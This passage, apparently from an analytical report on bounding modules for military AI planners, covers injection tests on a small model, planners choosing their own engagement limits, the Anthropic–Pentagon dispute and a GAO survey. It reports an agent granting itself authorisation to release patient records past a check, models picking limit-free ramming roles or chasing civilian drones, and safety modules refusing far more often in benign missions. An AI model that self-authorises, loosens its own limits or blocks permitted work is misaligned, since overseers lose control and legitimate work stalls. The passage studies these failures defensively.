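Those 60 refusals were correct, but even a correct refusal can do harm. The rule here protects medical records. If refusing to release a record delayed treatment for a patient who was bleeding to death, many doctors would rather break the rule, and a commander might want an emergency exception. The cost table above omits this harm because it counts only the module's mistakes. Recovery was also easier than it would be in a fight. The planner received the reason for each refusal, had a scripted response to it, and lost only one planning round, whereas the drone escorting the helicopter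 might not have time to plan again.

In the last test, a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, replaced the script and ran 12 missions in each of four conditions. When the team planted a malicious instruction in its input, the model reached the forbidden state in 6 of 12 missions without the module and in none with it. Without the planted instruction, the model reached that state in 1 of 12 missions without the module and in none with it.

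The module refused an average of 4.6 requests per benign mission and 2.4 per attacked mission, so most refusals occurred when nobody was trying to cause harm. The planner could often work around a refused step, and these refusals are consistent with the zero in the table, which counts whole legitimate sequences. But an operator who saw about twice as many refusals in benign missions as in attacked ones would learn to ignore them or ask for a looser setting. The result comes from one small model and 12 missions per condition, so it gives a reason to measure benign refusals in other systems but no basis for predicting how many there will be.

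### Planners that choose their own constraints

If the best limits change during a mission, one option is to let the planner change them. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that does this. Four defending robots guard an area against up to four intruders. Every three or five seconds, a language model assigns each defender one of four roles, which determines the limits its safety filter enforces.

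| Role | What the robot does | Minimum distance from intruders |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | holds a position on the perimeter | enforced |
| Recon | patrols areas nobody has watched recently | enforced |
| Capture | closes in with at least one other robot | enforced |
| Neutralize | rams the intruder, and both are lost | removed |

Acharya and colleagues describe rules of engagement in this design as "online tactical decision variables", which lets the same controller contain a drone for later examination or destroy it at once. But the filter's guarantee then depends on who chooses the role. If a commander chooses it, the filter keeps the robot within that role's limits, but if the planner chooses, the commander knows only that the robot will stay within the limits of some role the planner might pick. Because one of those roles has no minimum distance, the commander then has no guarantee that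 the robot will keep any distance.

The filter is also soft because, when it searches for the command closest to the desired one, it can break the limit by an amount ε for a penalty of λε². A large λ penalizes violations heavily but does not rule them out.

The models used this freedom very differently. Llama 3.3 70B relied overwhelmingly on ramming, yet intruders broke into its area more often than into any other model's. In a second experiment, the models also had to classify each contact from pictures as an enemy drone, a civilian drone or a bird. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent a robot after a civilian drone 134 times in 80 games. The filter could not catch such mistakes because the model that misclassified the contact also chose the limits for dealing with it.

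The experiment uses a flat, simplified world with perfect detection, and Acharya and colleagues do not claim that it represents real deployment. If the model repeatedly produces an unusable answer, the robots defend the perimeter until the next planning round, which is a sensible fallback.

Under Arkin's ethical governor, it takes two people to change the system's copy of the law of war or to force a prohibited attack, and the planner cannot be either of them. A similar rule for the robot defenders could require the planner to request the ramming role and a commander to approve it for a named target. For attacks too fast for that, the commander could approve the role in advance for one area and one hour.

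Requiring authorisation doesn't limit a planner that can authorise itself. Kekatos and colleagues found that their agent could use the software tool that grants authorisations. It could authorise itself to release a patient's record and then release it, and the module allowed this because an authorisation was on file. They fixed the fault by recording who issued each authorisation and accepting only those from somebody other than the agent. They also found three tools that could place a record somewhere without passing the location check. Every rule was correct, but the module didn't cover every way of reaching the forbidden result.

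Ramos Silva and Burke assume that the planner may be wrong. Their drone server treats a language model as an "untrusted commander", checks every command itself, and keeps a separate geofence and a log. In 110 simulated trials of geofence violations, no aircraft left the permitted zone. Position limits are the easiest kind, as Guardrails showed, but such a server could also hold a list of roles that the planner needs approval to assign.

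### A small change to an ethical robot

Two keys protect the settings from the planner and from one careless operator, but not from two key-holders who both want the wrong settings. The roboticists Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield showed in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018) that such people would have to change very little. In three experiments, they found it remarkably easy to modify a robot built to act ethically so that it behaved competitively or even aggressively.

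A robot needs the same knowledge to prevent harm as to cause it. Suppose a robot predicts how much each action a would benefit a nearby person, V(a), and chooses the action with the highest value. If someone puts a minus sign in front of V, the robot makes the same predictions but chooses whatever hurts the person most.

A bounding module for weapons has similar weak points. The rule that protects hospitals needs an accurate list of them, and reversing one inequality in the rule would permit attacks only near the listed hospitals. Deleting one hospital, widening the list of permitted targets or lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.75 would be harder to notice, and the module would enforce the new settings just as it did the old ones.

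Engineers can make such changes difficult to hide. The module can reject settings without two valid signatures, keep a record that operators can't erase, and run a set of known test cases, such as the convoy beside the hospital, after every change. But signatures only show who approved a setting, so an unlawful setting can still be properly signed. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering cannot prevent misuse and that governments have to deal with it through legislation.

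### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and its AI suppliers argued publicly over who may set limits on military AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of its model, Claude, and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. When Anthropic still refused, he designated it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of national security systems.

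These limits were promises in a contract that no software enforced. The court found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. Once deployed, the military version stays fixed, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. Unlike a limit enforced by a bounding module, a contractual limit depends on the customer's willingness to comply.

The Pentagon's case for "any lawful use" starts with accountability. The law already limits what the armed forces may do, and on this view officials who answer to the president, not a company's executives, should decide everything within those limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, objected that Anthropic's terms constrained the department "beyond what is in the law". He also said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for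 an exception. An officer facing an incoming missile could not wait for that call. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted an argument about false blocks when it upheld a designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The judges found the fear reasonable and held that the risk need not involve malice. Two of them had called the model unpredictable and a "black box" at the hearing in May, according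 to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

However, there was little evidence that Claude would refuse at a bad moment. Steptoe mentions an agency where Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions. This appears to be a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and the California court found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Judging the risk in combat requires a refusal rate for the military version, which neither side published. The model's unpredictability is also an awkward reason for removing limits, because it means nobody can predict when the model will propose an unlawful attack.

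Critics of the Pentagon add that "lawful" is a weak limit when the government using the weapon also decides what the law allows. US law does not forbid autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 leaves officials to decide how much human judgement is appropriate. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* also describes a brief in which 17 former officials argue that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. They also say that the Pentagon announced its decision first and supplied the reasons afterwards.

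The California court took much the same view of a second designation, made under a different statute, and ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Both rulings can stand because the statutes differ. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out, the government needed to win only one of the two cases, and contractors that rely on Claude for federal work remain exposed.

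Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The designation remained in effect in the meantime. Michael said on television that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*).

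Both sides have valid concerns that a better design could partly address. A commander needs to know before a mission what the system will refuse to do. A bounding module with written limits can provide that information, while a supplier's contract or a model's trained tendency to refuse can't. The module wouldn't settle whether anyone outside the chain of command should hold one of the keys needed to change the limits.

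### Terms accepted from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth announced the action against Anthropic. Along with a contractual condition, it offered a technical one, that its models would run only in the cloud and never on "edge devices" such as drones. The reasoning, as Transformer explains, is that an autonomous weapon must carry its model on board because an enemy can cut its connection to a data centre.

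The condition is easy to check, but it restricts only where the model runs, not what it decides. A model in a data centre could choose the targets, rank them and send the list to drones that need only a small vision model for the final approach. Anthropic rejected the distinction because battlefield networks increasingly link drones to the cloud. OpenAI also planned to run classifiers on how the Pentagon uses its models. A source familiar with the negotiations told The Verge that the classifiers could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a strike and would not be allowed to block a use the government considered legal.

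OpenAI's stated terms are close to the ones Anthropic wanted. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles from July that say OpenAI's contracts don't allow its technology to be used "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Depending on what "direct" means, this may not cover a model that only draws up the target list.

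Google's agreement allows any lawful purpose but excludes autonomous weapons, including target selection, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". This wording is about as flexible as the directive's. Dennis (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* that several of Google's AI researchers resigned over its military work. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, called the company's oversight insufficient for classified settings. But Cameron Chell, who runs the drone company Draganfly, told Dennis that safeguards generally slow progress and that adversaries are not waiting.

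### The GAO's survey of ten projects

If suppliers cannot observe how the armed forces use their models, the Pentagon has to check that use itself. On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, which include real-time monitoring.

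Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continue to monitor the system after deployment. They did not say that nobody would, some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of more than 300. But a bounding module must be monitored for as long as it is in use. Otherwise, nobody will notice when the classifier's labels become less reliable or when refusals suddenly rise after a planner is retrained.

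The office that teaches project teams about the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February, and the GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to address the shortage and clarify who is responsible for oversight, but had not carried them out by 22 October. Hegseth had argued in January that staffing and committee cycles lasting months and years were unacceptable in a race to build military AI. A project team can skip the monitoring without breaking a binding rule, because the principles are in a memorandum. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memorandum does not have the force of a department instruction.
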